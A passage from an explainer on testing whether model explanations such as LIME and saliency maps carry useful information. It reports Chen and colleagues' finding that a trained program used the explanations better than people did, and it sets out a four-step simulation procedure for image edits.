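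Even with only two inputs, people failed to use much of the information in the explanations. Chen and colleagues trained a computer program on the same questions and explanations. With LIME, it answered 92.9 per cent of questions correctly after four practice questions and 99.7 per cent after 1,000. Without an explanation, it reached only 60.3 per cent after 1,000. Many participants learned to read LIME correctly but others didn't, which explains the wide interval in the table.

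They recommend running such a program before recruiting people, to find out whether an explanation contains the information needed for the task. For edits to images, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Make a large number of edits of the planned kind and record the classifier's output before and after each one.
2. Train a program to predict the effect from the original image, its output, the planned edit and the saliency map.
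3. Train a second program in the same way without the map.
4. Compare the two programs on edits and photographs that neither has seen.

If the map doesn't improve the program's predictions, it probably won't improve people's predictions either, although a weak program may miss something a person would see. If the map does help, the developer still needs to test it with people, who may misread it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the approach on numerical data, where the program needed very few examples. With photographs it may need thousands, but once the developer has automated the edits, collecting the examples takes less effort than recruiting another 125 participants.
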